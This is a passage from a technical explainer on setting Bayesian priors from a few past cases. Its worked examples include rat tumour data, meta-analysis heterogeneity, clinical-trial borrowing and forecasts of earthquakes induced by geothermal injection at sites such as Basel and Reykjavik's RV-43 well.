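Both fits treat each past estimate as the true value for its site. But estimates contain errors, which make them more spread out than the true values, so a prior fitted to the estimates is too wide.

The standard example comes from cancer tests on laboratory rats, and the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis*, by Gelman and others, made it well known. The aim is to estimate the probability that an untreated female rat of the F344 strain develops a tumour. *Rat tumor example*, a university teaching page, traces the data to Tarone (1982). There are 70 past groups of untreated rats and one new group, in which 4 of 14 rats had tumours.

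The observed shares in the 70 past groups have a mean of 0.136 and a standard deviation of 0.103. Matching these gives approximately Beta(1.4, 8.6), the estimate that R Documentation's *rats* reports. Updating this prior with the new group gives Beta(5.4, 18.6), which has a mean of 22.5%, compared with the new group's observed share of 28.6%.

But most of the groups had only about 20 rats. If every group had the same true tumour probability of 13.6%, the share of rats with tumours would still vary by chance between groups of 20, with a standard deviation of 0.077. To find how much the true probabilities vary, the analyst has to subtract the variance due to chance from the total variance.

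For a group of n rats with a true probability θ, the variance of the observed share is θ(1 − θ)/n. If V is the variance of the true probabilities between groups, m their mean, and h the average of 1/n over the groups, the variance of the observed shares should be about

V + h[m(1 − m) − V]

Setting this equal to the observed variance and solving for V gives

V = [observed variance − h·m(1 − m)] / (1 − h)

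The counts Pekos lists for all the groups give an h of 0.0462. The observed variance is 0.0106 and the corrected variance V is 0.0054, so about half of the apparent variation between groups was chance. A beta distribution with the corrected variance is Beta(2.8, 17.8), which carries as much weight as data from about 21 rats, compared with 10 without the correction.

Without this correction, the forecast gives past experience too little weight and follows the new data too closely. Correcting the prior lowers the estimate for the new group from 22.5% to 19.7%.

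The correction matters less for the injection data. If a site's tail contains N earthquakes, the standard error of τ is roughly τ/√N. Basel's tail had about 200, so its τ of 1.12 days has a standard error of about 0.08 days. Even if every site had recorded only ten earthquakes in its tail, estimation error would account for 16% of the variance of the seven values. Broccardo and colleagues want their prior to reflect both the variation between sites and the uncertainty of the estimates. Strictly, though, an error in measuring Basel's τ does not affect how far a new site's τ might differ from the others, so it should not widen the prior.

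### Fitting the raw counts

Maximum likelihood can account for chance automatically if the analyst fits the counts instead of the estimates. Suppose the true probability for a group comes from Beta(a,b) and y of its n rats have tumours. Averaging over the unknown probability gives the *beta-binomial* distribution:

P(y) = C(n,y) × B(a+y, b+n−y) / B(a,b)

where C(n,y) is the number of ways to choose y rats from n. The analyst multiplies these probabilities over all the groups and finds the a and b that make the product largest. A group of 50 rats automatically counts for more than a group of 10, and a group without tumours causes no difficulty.

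| Method | Prior from the 70 groups | Number of rats it is worth | Estimate for the new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moments of the observed shares | Beta(1.4, 8.6) | 10 | 22.5% |
| Moments, with chance subtracted | Beta(2.8, 17.8) | 21 | 19.7% |
| Maximum likelihood on the counts | Beta(2.3, 14.1) | 16 | 20.7% |

The moment method counts every group equally, which partly explains why the last two rows differ.

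For event rates, the corresponding model is the *gamma-Poisson*. If a plant's failure rate comes from Gamma(a,b), the probability of k failures in t years is

P(k) = Γ(a+k) / [Γ(a) k!] × [b/(b+t)]ᵃ × [t/(b+t)]ᵏ

Nuclear safety engineers use this model because important components fail so rarely that many plants have too few failures to give a useful rate on their own. Suppose six plants have each run the same type of pump for 20 years, with 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 failures. The average rate is 0.1 failures a year. The observed rates have a variance of 0.008, but chance alone would produce 0.1/20, or 0.005, which leaves 0.003 as variation between plants.

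| Method | Prior | Expected rate at a new plant after 10 years without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Moments of the observed rates | Gamma(1.25, 12.5) | One failure in 18 years |
| Moments, with chance subtracted | Gamma(3.3, 33) | One failure in 13 years |
| Maximum likelihood on the counts | Gamma(5.4, 54) | One failure in 12 years |

The uncorrected fit makes the new plant look safer than the other fits do, because its weak prior gives more weight to the plant's ten quiet years. The maximum likelihood fit is not much more trustworthy. The six counts are only 1.16 times as probable under the best-fitting gamma distribution as they would be if all six plants had the same failure rate, so they provide little evidence of whether the rates vary moderately or not at all.

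An analyst who doubts that the rates follow a gamma distribution can use a *nonparametric* method, which does not assume a particular family of distributions. *Performance of empirical Bayes estimation techniques used in probabilistic risk assessment* compares several approaches on simulated and real nuclear component data, including a nonparametric one that recovers the prior by solving an integral equation. Nonparametric methods are most useful with records from many plants, since six counts provide very little information about the shape of the distribution.

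### Giving the hyperparameters their own prior

All the fits so far are empirical Bayes, so they leave out the uncertainty about the hyperparameters. A full hierarchical model keeps it. The analyst chooses a prior p(a,b) for the hyperparameters and updates it with the past counts:

p(a,b | data) ∝ p(a,b) × Π B(a+yⱼ, b+nⱼ−yⱼ) / B(a,b)

where the product runs over the groups. A forecast then averages over all the plausible pairs, with more weight on the pairs that fit better.

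The prior p(a,b) must fall fast enough as a + b grows, because the groups become more alike and the likelihood levels off above zero. Otherwise, the posterior has infinite total probability and is not a valid distribution. *Bayesian Data Analysis* describes the beta distribution by its mean, a/(a+b), and by (a+b)^(−½), a rough stand-in for its standard deviation (reader's question to Gelman, 2015). A prior that is flat in those two quantities is proportional to (a+b)^(−5/2), which falls fast enough for the rat data.

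With so many groups, a hierarchical fit gives nearly the same values as maximum likelihood. *Rat tumor in Racket.Gamble* quotes a hierarchical fit in the software package PyMC, in which a averages 2.39 and b averages 14.18. Maximum likelihood gave 2.3 and 14.1.

The seven values of τ are a different matter. To keep the calculation simple, suppose the shape is known to be 1, which the data allow, and only the rate b is uncertain. With a prior proportional to 1/b, the posterior for b is Gamma(7, 35.05), where 35.05 is the sum of the seven values. Averaging over it gives

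P(τ > t) = [35.05/(35.05 + t)]⁷

For t = 20 days, this is 4.2%, whereas using only the best estimate of the rate gives 1.8%. For t = 50 days, the two answers are 0.2% and 0.005%, a 40-fold difference. Letting the shape vary too would add more uncertainty. The hierarchical model is therefore most useful for forecasting extremes from a few cases, as someone planning an injection under a city needs to do.

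### What five groups can tell

The rat data also show how unstable a fit becomes with only a few cases. An analyst might have had just five of the 70 past groups. The table shows five such sets, chosen using successive pairs of digits of π so that nobody could pick convenient ones.

| Set of five groups | Moments of the observed shares | With chance subtracted | Estimate for the new group, with chance subtracted |
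|---|---|---|---|
| First | Beta(0.7, 5.9) | Beta(1.3, 10.4) | 20.7% |
| Second | Beta(8.1, 47) | No variation left | 14.6% |
| Third | Beta(2.0, 10) | Beta(4.0, 20.5) | 20.8% |
| Fourth | Beta(1.3, 8.2) | Beta(2.3, 14.0) | 20.7% |
| Fifth | Beta(0.6, 4.0) | Beta(0.8, 5.4) | 23.7% |

The means are fairly stable, at 11 to 16%, but the strength of the prior ranges from 4.5 to 55 rats before the correction, even though all five sets come from the same 70 groups. In the second set, the observed shares vary less than we would expect from chance alone. Subtracting the variance expected from chance therefore leaves a negative variance, which the analyst has to replace with zero. The prior then puts all its probability on 14.6%, so the 4 tumours among the 14 new rats have no effect on the estimate.

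Four of the five corrected fits give an estimate within about 4 percentage points of the estimate from all 70 groups. That is close enough for a forecaster who needs only a rough average, but not for one who needs the chance of an unusually high tumour rate.

The same problem affects the activation feedback a_fb. Its six values, one per experiment, had a standard deviation of 1.00. If the true values follow a normal distribution and estimation error is small, a 95% confidence interval for the real standard deviation is 0.62 to 2.5. A site one standard deviation above average would produce four times as many earthquakes per cubic metre as the average site at the lower end of this interval, and about 280 times as many at the upper end. Ten experiments with the same standard deviation would narrow the interval to 0.69 to 1.8, and three would widen it to 0.52 to 6.3.

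### When the estimated variation is zero

Medical researchers meet this problem constantly in *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of several studies of the same treatment. The usual model assumes that study i has a true effect θᵢ and that these effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ. Its standard deviation, called the *heterogeneity*, describes how much the studies really differ. Researchers write it as τ, but it has nothing to do with the relaxation time, so it is called H here:

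yᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, σᵢ²)

θᵢ ~ N(μ, H²)

where yᵢ is the observed effect and σᵢ is its standard error.

*Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events* (2018) examined 37,773 meta-analyses from the Cochrane database of medical reviews and found that 66% had five or fewer studies. In *Generalized inferential models for meta-analyses based on few studies*, Cahoon and Martin (2019) say that heterogeneity is hard to estimate reliably from seven or fewer studies. They propose a method that doesn't need an accurate estimate of it, which helps when estimating the average effect, but a forecaster with a new case still needs to know how much cases differ.

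In the Cochrane data, 37% of the maximum likelihood estimates of H were zero. A zero estimate is weak evidence that the studies agree. Even when the true heterogeneity is as large as the standard error of each study, a simple moment estimate is zero 39% of the time with three studies, 26% with five and 12% with ten. An analyst who accepts a zero estimate treats the past cases as identical and gives the new case a prior that is much too narrow.

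*The Quantification of Replicability* (2026), a paper on how well genetic findings replicate across studies, recommends a proper prior on the heterogeneity (one whose total probability is finite) to prevent such a collapse. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, discuss which prior to use with two to five studies. They favour distributions that are roughly flat near zero and then decline, such as the *half-normal* (the right-hand half of a normal distribution centred on zero). Half-Student-t and half-Cauchy distributions have a similar shape but give more probability to very large heterogeneity.

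A flat prior on H does not give a valid posterior with fewer than three studies, and Röver and colleagues consider it overly conservative in general. They also advise against the *inverse-gamma* distribution, which many analysts choose because it is conjugate in a simpler problem where they observe the varying quantities directly. In that problem, two different values are enough to prove that the variance is above zero. In a meta-analysis, two studies can have different results even if H is zero, so the same reasoning does not justify an inverse-gamma prior, which rules out zero. Results with this prior also tend to depend heavily on its exact settings.

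For a_fb, a half-normal prior with a scale of 1 gives a 5% chance that the standard deviation between sites exceeds 1.96. After combining this prior with the six experiments, there is a 2.5% chance that the standard deviation exceeds 1.9. With a flat prior, there is a 2.5% chance that it exceeds 3.2. The six experiments aren't enough to choose between these priors, so the analyst has to justify the scale. One way is to ask an expert how much the response could plausibly differ between two sites. If the analyst is still unsure, a larger scale is safer, because overestimating the variation mainly makes the forecast less certain.

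*Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (2016) compares three priors of this kind for trials in rare diseases. One gives a 50% probability to very large heterogeneity, which the paper describes as unrealistic in most cases but includes to test how much the results depend on the prior.

The scale can also come from other problems of the same kind. *The Quantification of Replicability* deals with pairs of a genetic variant and a protein that regulates genes. Too few studies exist to estimate the heterogeneity for any one pair, so the method estimates the typical heterogeneity from many other pairs. *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022) does the same in medicine, using earlier meta-analyses.

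An analyst who fits a prior to estimates from past cases has to decide whether to keep the zeros. In the Cochrane data, the 95th percentile of the estimates of H was 1.05 with the zeros and 1.51 without them. Keeping them treats many failures to detect variation as proof that there was none. But dropping them excludes the meta-analyses whose studies really did agree. Fitting all the original data together avoids the choice.

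### When there is only one past case

One case isn't enough to estimate how much cases vary. Epifani, Ladelli and Pievatolo (2013), in *Bayesian estimation for a parametric Markov Renewal model applied to seismic data*, faced this problem with earthquakes in the northern Apennines in Italy. They modelled the waiting time between earthquakes, with a separate distribution for each combination of the last earthquake's size class and the next one's. They set the priors using a "learning dataset" from another Italian region.

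Their rules depend on how many waiting times that dataset contains for a given combination. If there are two or more, they set the hyperparameters from the average logarithm and the median of the times. If there is only one, they treat it as a guess at the median. If there are none, they let the median lie anywhere in a wide interval. The number of past waiting times also determines how strong the prior is.

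That last rule assumes that the two regions behave alike, but their waiting times differed. When one small earthquake followed another, the median wait was 105 days in the learning region (114 waits) and 204 days in the region under study (65 waits). Ten of those 65 waits (15%) fell outside the model's 95% intervals, eight of them because they were too long. Epifani and colleagues attribute the excess of long waits to the difference between the medians, although they suggest other possible causes for the most extreme values. The 114 waits gave precise information about the learning region but not about how much regions differ. An analyst in this position has to estimate that variation from expert judgement or comparable regions, and widen the prior accordingly.

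### Judgement or estimation

Some Bayesian statisticians argue that analysts should not use moments or maximum likelihood to set a prior. These classical techniques treat the hyperparameters as fixed numbers to estimate from data, whereas a prior should express what someone believes. These statisticians consider it incoherent to mix the two approaches and think the hyperparameters should come from expert judgement. *Modelos Jerarquicos*, a set of notes on the rat example, makes the related point that matching moments is not a Bayesian calculation, because it does not start from a full probability model.

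In *Bayesian Treatment of Induced Seismicity in Probabilistic Seismic-Hazard Analysis*, Baker and Gupta choose a prior without fitting it to past cases. For the yearly rate of earthquakes after injection begins, they use a gamma distribution with a shape of 0.1 and a rate of 5 years. Its mean is 0.02 earthquakes a year, and it gives only about a 1 in 7,000 chance that the rate is above one a year. After four earthquakes in the first year, that chance rises to about one in six, because the prior is weak enough for a few observations to change it substantially.

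The objection applies more to the shortcut than to the use of past cases. In a hierarchical model, the analyst states a prior for the hyperparameters and updates it by Bayes' rule, which is coherent. Empirical Bayes approximates this analysis, and the analyst can check how closely. The approximation was very good for the 70 rat groups and poor for large values of τ. Röver and colleagues also describe a pragmatic view, which judges a prior only by how well the resulting estimates perform.

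Relying on judgement alone also has problems, because experts on induced earthquakes learned much of what they know from the same few sites, and the ranges people estimate are usually too narrow. When a prior is fitted to records, others can at least check the calculation.

With six injection experiments, a sensible compromise is to estimate the average from the data, which can be done reasonably well, and to use expert judgement to set the prior on the variation between sites. The result is a prior for a new site. The analyst should not use it to re-estimate the six old sites, because it already uses their data.

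## Parameters that vary together

In the 2017 prior for Basel, a_fb, b and τ are independent. Independent distributions allow combinations of values that have not been observed at any site. Because a forecast combines the parameters, it can look unreasonable even when each parameter's distribution looks reasonable.

### The spread of a_fb − 2b

When an operator injects V cubic metres, the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more during the injection is 10^(a_fb − 2b) × V. The parameters a_fb and b therefore affect this forecast only through a_fb − 2b, which the table gives for the eight stimulations that Mignan and colleagues analysed.

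| Stimulation | a_fb − 2b | Expected earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more per 10,000 m³ |
|---|---|---|
| Basel, 2006 | −3.06 | 8.7 |
| Garvin, 2011 | −2.89 | 12.9 |
| KTB, 1994, first | −3.31 | 4.9 |
| KTB, 1994, second | −3.39 | 4.1 |
| Paradox Valley, 1994 | −4.56 | 0.3 |
| Newberry, 2012 | −4.40 | 0.4 |
| Newberry, 2014, first | −3.56 | 2.8 |
| Newberry, 2014, second | −3.70 | 2.0 |

Basel has by far the highest a_fb, but its high b makes larger earthquakes rare, so it comes second to Garvin.

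The eight values have a standard deviation of 0.60. To see what independent priors would imply, start from the formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(a_fb − 2b) = Var(a_fb) + 4 Var(b) − 4 Cov(a_fb, b)

The standard deviations of a_fb and b are 0.853 and 0.255, so the first two terms of the variance are 0.728 and 0.260. Independent priors set the covariance to zero, which leaves a variance of 0.988 and a standard deviation of 0.99. In the table, however, a_fb and b have a correlation of 0.73 and a covariance of 0.158. Subtracting four times the covariance from 0.988 gives a variance of 0.357, which matches the observed standard deviation of 0.60.

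If a_fb − 2b follows a normal distribution, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations each way. With the observed standard deviation, that is a factor of 10 each way in the number of earthquakes, compared with a factor of 43 with independent priors. For 10,000 cubic metres, the range is 0.3 to 24 earthquakes with the observed standard deviation and 0.06 to 106 with independent priors.

The extra width comes from sites that nobody has observed. A site with Basel's a_fb and Garvin's b would produce about 360 earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more per 10,000 cubic metres, 28 times as many as Garvin. The gap grows with magnitude. For earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, the factors are 15 and about 150.

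This calculation shows how much dependence can matter, but it is weak evidence that a high a_fb generally goes with a high b. Without Basel, the correlation is 0.04, and the two standard deviations are 0.60 and 0.61. Even with Basel, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.04 to 0.95.

A different list of cases can reverse the sign of the correlation. Among the 13 stimulations compiled for the planned project in Iceland, the correlation is −0.17, so independent priors would make the range slightly too narrow, with a standard deviation of 1.57 instead of 1.69. The correlation is negative because of two stimulations at Soultz that combine a very low a_fb with a very high b. Without them it is 0.41.

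### What the posterior can and can't recover

Broccardo and colleagues defend their independent prior by pointing out that the posterior captures whatever correlation the data contain, as it did for Basel.

That correlation between a_fb and b arises because the number of earthquakes observed above the cut-off magnitude m₀ at a site depends on a_fb − b·m₀. If b is higher than the best estimate, a_fb must be higher too for the formula to give the observed count. The posterior therefore shows which combinations fit one site. A prior for a new site has to describe which combinations occur across sites, which can't be learned from one site's posterior.

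Before injection starts there are no earthquakes to learn from, so the forecast comes entirely from the prior. This is also when the operator and the authorities decide whether to go ahead.

Even if the instruments recorded enough early earthquakes to fix a_fb − 0.8b exactly, the forecast for magnitude 2 would still depend on another 1.2b. If b is as uncertain as the eight stimulations suggest, the forecast would remain uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction.

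### The Geldinganes forecast

Reykjavik Energy wanted more hot water from RV-43, an existing well on the Geldinganes peninsula in Reykjavik, and planned to inject about 18,000 cubic metres of water in three stages over 12 days. For this project, Broccardo and colleagues gave each of the 13 observed pairs of a_fb and b a weight of 1/13 instead of fitting beta or gamma distributions. They kept the pairs intact because the two parameters are correlated.

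A reviewer asked for the reasoning behind the weights. Broccardo, Mignan and colleagues answered in their published reply, *Discussion on*, that little was known in advance and the range of possible values was wide. That is a fair reason not to favour one case, but equal weights are still a judgement because they give more total weight to sites with several stimulations.

The next table shows what each pair implies for a volume V of 18,000 cubic metres, ignoring earthquakes after pumping stops. The average largest magnitude is approximately (a_fb + log₁₀V + 0.25)/b.

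| Past stimulation | a_fb | b | Expected earthquakes above magnitude 2 | Average largest magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper Basin, Australia, 2003 | −0.9 | 0.8 | 57 | 4.5 |
| Soultz, 2000 | −0.5 | 1.1 | 36 | 3.6 |
| KTB, 1994 | −1.4 | 0.9 | 11 | 3.5 |
| Newberry, 2014 | −1.6 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Basel, 2006 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 14 | 2.9 |
| Ogachi, Japan, 1991 | −2.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Newberry, 2012 | −2.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
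| Paradox Valley, 1994 | −2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Soultz, 1993 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Ogachi, 1993 | −3.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Soultz, 1996 | −3.1 | 1.8 | 0.004 | 0.8 |
| Soultz, 1995 | −3.8 | 2.2 | 0.0001 | 0.3 |
| KTB, 2004–5 | −4.2 | 1.1 | 0.007 | 0.3 |

Broccardo and colleagues averaged the 13 distributions and got an expected largest magnitude of 2.25, with a 5–95% range of 0.10 to 4.45. The figures in the table are close to these. Their expected counts, however, are about 2.4 times as high as those in the table, as if 43,800 cubic metres had been injected, perhaps because the counts include a long tail after injection.

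The combined distribution has many peaks because each pair contributes its own, and the peaks are narrow where b is high. Broccardo and colleagues call the multiple peaks inevitable with so few cases. The ends of the range depend on very few cases. Cooper Basin supplies about 70% of the probability above 4.45, and without it the upper end would fall to about 3.9. Nearly all the probability below 0.10 comes from KTB in 2004–5 and Soultz in 1995.

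Treating a_fb and b as independent, so that every a_fb could occur with every b, would also have changed the forecast. The expected largest magnitude would have stayed at 2.2, but the upper end of the range would have risen to about 5.1. In this list, independence slightly narrows the range for the number of earthquakes above magnitude 2 but widens the range for the largest magnitude, so an analyst has to check the effect on the quantity that matters for the decision.

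The second forecast came from a physics-based model that simulates water pressure spreading through fractured rock with randomly scattered faults. Broccardo and colleagues ran it with every combination of five fracture spacings, six values of b and two fracture widths, and weighted the 60 scenarios equally.

| Forecast | Expected largest magnitude | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 13 observed pairs | 2.25 | 0.10 to 4.45 |
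| Physics-based model | 2.09 | 1.19 to 3.42 |

The physics-based forecast is smoother and much narrower. Broccardo and colleagues warn that it may be overfitted, because the model ignores the uncertainty in its stress measurements, which may not describe the rock at the well. The team extrapolated those measurements from boreholes a few hundred metres deep elsewhere in Reykjavik.

They gave each model half the weight in the risk calculation. They compared the median risk with the safety limits, found it acceptable and recommended going ahead. A median depends little on extreme cases such as Cooper Basin, so the decision was less sensitive to the tails than the published ranges suggest.

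### What happened when the well was stimulated

*Soft stimulation treatment of geothermal well RV-43* (Hofmann, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) reports that during the stimulation in October 2019 the operator injected more than 20,000 cubic metres in four stages, and that nobody felt an earthquake. The network recorded 70 tiny earthquakes, all during the third stage. The largest had a magnitude of −0.01, below both forecast ranges. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the risk was substantially lower than the advance study had assumed.

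The team made the forecasts before the injection, although the journal published them eight months after it, so the result is a real test, but only one. The forecast based on the 13 pairs gave about a 45% chance that no earthquake would reach magnitude 2, so the absence of felt earthquakes was unsurprising. The largest magnitude, −0.01, was more surprising, at about the 3rd percentile of that forecast.

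But the injection did not go as planned. In the first stage, which used 14,866 cubic metres, water flowed past the seals meant to confine it, and some escaped through a leak in the well's casing. The third stage used only 4,731 cubic metres. If only the third stage's water counts, −0.01 is inside the range forecast from the pairs, at about the 10th percentile. The same correction lowers the bottom of the physics-based range by at most 0.8, to about 0.4, so −0.01 is still below it. This fits the warning about overfitting. The operator also varied the flow in cycles intended to reduce earthquakes. Neither forecast took this into account, and the third stage had too few earthquakes to show whether it worked.

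### Giving past cases unequal weights

The well's own history could have improved the forecast from the pairs. A 2001 stimulation of RV-43 injected at least 1,900 cubic metres without any reported earthquake of magnitude 2 or more. The physics-based model used this fact, but it had no effect on the weights of the 13 pairs, which were all equal.

Bayes' rule shows how to include it. Each pair's new weight is proportional to the probability of seeing no such earthquake:

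weight ∝ exp[−1,900 × 10^(a_fb − 2b)]

If the rock had responded like Cooper Basin, the 2001 injection should have caused about six earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more, and the chance of none would have been 0.25%. Cooper Basin's weight therefore falls from 7.7% to 0.03%. The expected largest magnitude in the new forecast falls from 2.2 to 1.6, and the upper end of the range falls from 4.45 to about 3.5.

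The full adjustment would probably go too far. Hofmann and colleagues describe temperature measurements showing that most of the water injected in 2001 entered the rock near a depth of 700 metres along the well. None reached the deepest part of the well, which the operator stimulated in the third stage in 2019. The quiet 2001 injection was therefore good evidence about the upper rock but much weaker evidence about the rock below.

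### Four remedies compared

Keeping the observed pairs preserves any form of dependence between the parameters, with no need to estimate it, and lets anyone trace a surprising forecast back to the cases behind it. However, it treats the past pairs as the only possible ones. When new data arrive, Bayes' rule can only shift weight among those pairs, and if the new site resembles none of them, the weight concentrates on the least bad match. Replacing each pair with a small two-dimensional distribution around it reduces this problem. The forecast also depends on how the pairs are weighted. Weighting each site equally, instead of each stimulation, would raise the expected largest magnitude at Geldinganes from 2.2 to 2.5.

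Another option is to replace a_fb with r = a_fb − 2b, give r and b separate priors, and recover a_fb as r + 2b for the rate formula. The forecast for magnitude 2 then has the right spread. In the eight stimulations, r and b have a correlation of only 0.18, so treating them as independent does little harm. In the list of 13, the correlation is −0.66, and assuming independence would make the range for magnitude 4 too narrow. An analyst should therefore define r at the magnitude that matters most.

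A *joint distribution* includes the correlation explicitly. The simplest choice is a two-dimensional normal distribution. An analyst who wants to keep the beta distributions can link them with a *copula*, a function that adds dependence without changing either distribution. Both methods need a value for the correlation, which a few cases can't determine. As the correlation varies across its confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.95, the 90% range for the number of earthquakes above magnitude 2 varies from a factor of 5 each way to a factor of 40. The correlation therefore needs its own prior, like any other uncertain hyperparameter.

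An analyst can also *elicit the forecast quantity itself* by asking experts how many earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more they expect from the planned injection. This avoids the correlation if the forecast will be used only once. But to update the forecast using the many smaller earthquakes that occur first, the analyst also needs the experts' views of b, and should ask whether the expected number would change if b turned out to be 1.5 instead of 1.

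With about a dozen comparable cases, the observed pairs are a good basis for a forecast made before the start, and r and b are convenient for updating it. With fewer cases, the dependence between the parameters has to come mostly from expert judgement. Whichever method the analyst chooses, it is worth drawing random values from the finished prior, calculating the number of earthquakes for each, and showing the resulting range to an expert. An expert who accepted the separate ranges for a_fb and b may still object to a forecast of 0.06 to 106 earthquakes.

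## Deciding how much the prior should count

Two forecasters who both think a response rate is probably near 30% may need data from different numbers of new patients to change their minds. Statisticians measure the strength of a prior by its *effective sample size*, the number of observations that would carry the same information.

### What a prior is worth

A Beta(a,b) prior on a proportion carries as much weight as a + b observations, and a Gamma(a,b) prior on an event rate carries as much weight as b years of records. If single observations have variance σ² and their mean has a normal prior with variance v, the prior carries as much weight as σ²/v observations.

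Other priors have no such shortcut, and published definitions of the effective sample size can give very different results. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) compares several. One definition counts how many observations would give an estimate with the same variance as the prior. Another compares the curvature of the log prior at its mean with the information in one observation. The two agree for a normal prior but not for a heavy-tailed one, because rare extreme values greatly increase the variance but barely affect the curvature in the middle. For one Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom, the variance definition gives 33 observations and the curvature definition gives 133.

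Neuenschwander and colleagues propose averaging the curvature over the whole prior:

ESS = E[i(θ)/i₁(θ)], with i(θ) = −d² log p(θ)/dθ²

where i₁(θ) is the expected information in one observation. This gives 67 for the same Student-t prior. They defend it with a simple requirement: after N new observations, the effective sample size should on average have grown by exactly N. In their simulation with ten new observations, subtracting the ten left 48 under the variance definition, which had started at 33, and 110 under the curvature definition, which had started at 133. Their own definition stayed at 67. The older definitions don't always fail, however. In the many-parameter models of *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026), three of the five definitions tested meet the requirement exactly, including the curvature one.

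### Many observations in few cases

Before a trial of secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, the investigators had placebo results from eight earlier trials with a total of 513 patients. The response rates in those trials ranged from 12% to 37%. Neuenschwander and colleagues calculate that the resulting prior for the new placebo group carries only as much information as 36 to 38 patients would, or about 26 if the analyst approximates it with a single beta distribution.

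The loss comes from the differences between trials. Suppose k past cases have n observations each, and the true values vary between cases with a known standard deviation H. The prior for a new case is then worth about

σ² / [H² + (H² + σ²/n)/k]

observations. On the log-odds scale, where σ² is 1/[p(1 − p)] for a proportion p, a response rate of 25% gives a σ² of 5.33. In *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019), the estimate of H for these eight trials is 0.38. With eight trials of 64 patients, the formula gives 31 patients. Unlimited patients in each of the eight trials would raise that only to 33, and unlimited trials only to 37, because the new trial could still differ from the average.

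The injection data are a more extreme example. The prior from the six experiments gives a_fb a standard deviation of 1.00. If b is known, an estimate of a_fb from N earthquakes at the new site has a standard error of roughly 0.43/√N. The prior therefore carries less information than one earthquake at the new site, although Basel alone supplied about a thousand. This helps explain why uncertainty about a_fb shrank so soon after the Basel injection began.

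### The power prior

Three common methods reduce the weight of past data, and one example can show how they differ. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) uses the example of a hypothetical cancer drug that worked in 12 of 40 adults and will now be tested in 40 children. If we start from Beta(½,½) and count every adult in full, the prior for the children is Beta(12.5, 28.5).

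A *power prior* raises the likelihood of the old data to a power δ between 0 and 1:

p(θ | old data, δ) ∝ L(θ; old data)^δ × p₀(θ)

where p₀ is the prior from before the old data. With y₀ successes in n₀ old trials and p₀ = Beta(a₀,b₀), this gives Beta(a₀ + δy₀, b₀ + δ(n₀ − y₀)). Setting δ to one half makes each adult count as half a child, and the prior becomes Beta(6.5, 14.5), worth 21 patients. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) cites a proof that power priors are the best compromise, in an information-theoretic sense, between ignoring the old data and pooling them completely.

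The discount stays the same no matter how much the old and new data disagree. If 24 of the 40 children respond, a very surprising result given the adult data, the prior still lowers the estimate from 60% to 50%.

Analysts who don't want to choose δ can give it a prior and update it, but one old data set and one new one contain very little information about how much data sets differ. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that if δ starts with a flat prior and the two data sets match perfectly, then even with unlimited observations the distribution of δ only approaches Beta(1.5, 1), and its mean rises from 0.5 to 0.6. *ANPP* (2024) reports that if there is any real discrepancy, δ goes to zero as the data grow. It is often better to fix δ at a value the analyst can defend and to report results for a few other values as well.

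### The meta-analytic-predictive prior

A *meta-analytic-predictive prior* is a hierarchical model's prediction for a new trial, based on past trials. The variation between trials, H, determines how much the past data are discounted, and it has a more concrete meaning than the exponent in a power prior.

With a single past trial the calculation is short. Röver and Friede (2025), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, show that if the past estimate is y₁ with standard error s₁, and the average over all trials has a flat prior, the new trial's true value has mean y₁ and variance

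s₁² + 2H²

The 2 appears because both trials can differ from the average. For a fixed H, this is the same as a power prior with

δ = 1/(1 + 2H²/s₁²)

In the adult data, the log-odds are −0.85 and s₁ is 0.345. An H of 0.25 corresponds to a δ of 0.49, so the 40 adults count as about 20 children. With an H of 0.5 they count as 8, and with an H of 1 they count as 2.

Because one past trial can't show how much trials differ, the discount depends heavily on the prior for H. Röver and Friede illustrate this with Alport syndrome, a rare kidney disease, for which an observational study had 70 patients and a randomised trial recruited only 20. With half-normal priors on H of scale 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the 70 patients count as 46, 27 and 13. The prior's shape matters much less than its scale. Seven differently shaped priors with the same median gave 23 to 27 patients. With the half-normal prior of scale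 0.5, including the observational study narrowed the 95% interval for the drug's hazard ratio from 0.12–2.20 to 0.19–1.39. In their other example, a heart failure trial with 3,445 patients counts as only 399 for the next trial, even with a scale of 0.25.

Penn gives an example with three past trials. The fitted prior for the log-odds has a mean of −0.86, equivalent to a response rate of 30%, and a standard deviation of 0.33. The prior on H is half-normal with a scale of 1. To see how strongly such a result depends on H, suppose each trial had 50 patients and H were known:

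| Assumed variation H | Standard deviation for a new trial | 95% range for its response rate | Worth in patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 23–37% | 150 |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 18–45% | 42 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 11–58% | 13 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 4–81% | 4 |

Penn's 0.33 matches an H of about 0.25, which is surprisingly low for a half-normal prior with a scale of 1. Even if three trials of 50 patients had identical results, that prior would give a standard deviation of about 0.56 for a new trial and about 0.32 for the average of all trials. The published figure may therefore describe the average, in which case a prior based on it would be too narrow for a new trial. Anyone who uses such software should check which of the two it prints.

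### The robust mixture

The third method allows for the possibility that the past data are irrelevant. A *robust mixture* combines the prior from past data with a vague one:

p(θ) = w × p_past(θ) + (1 − w) × p_vague(θ)

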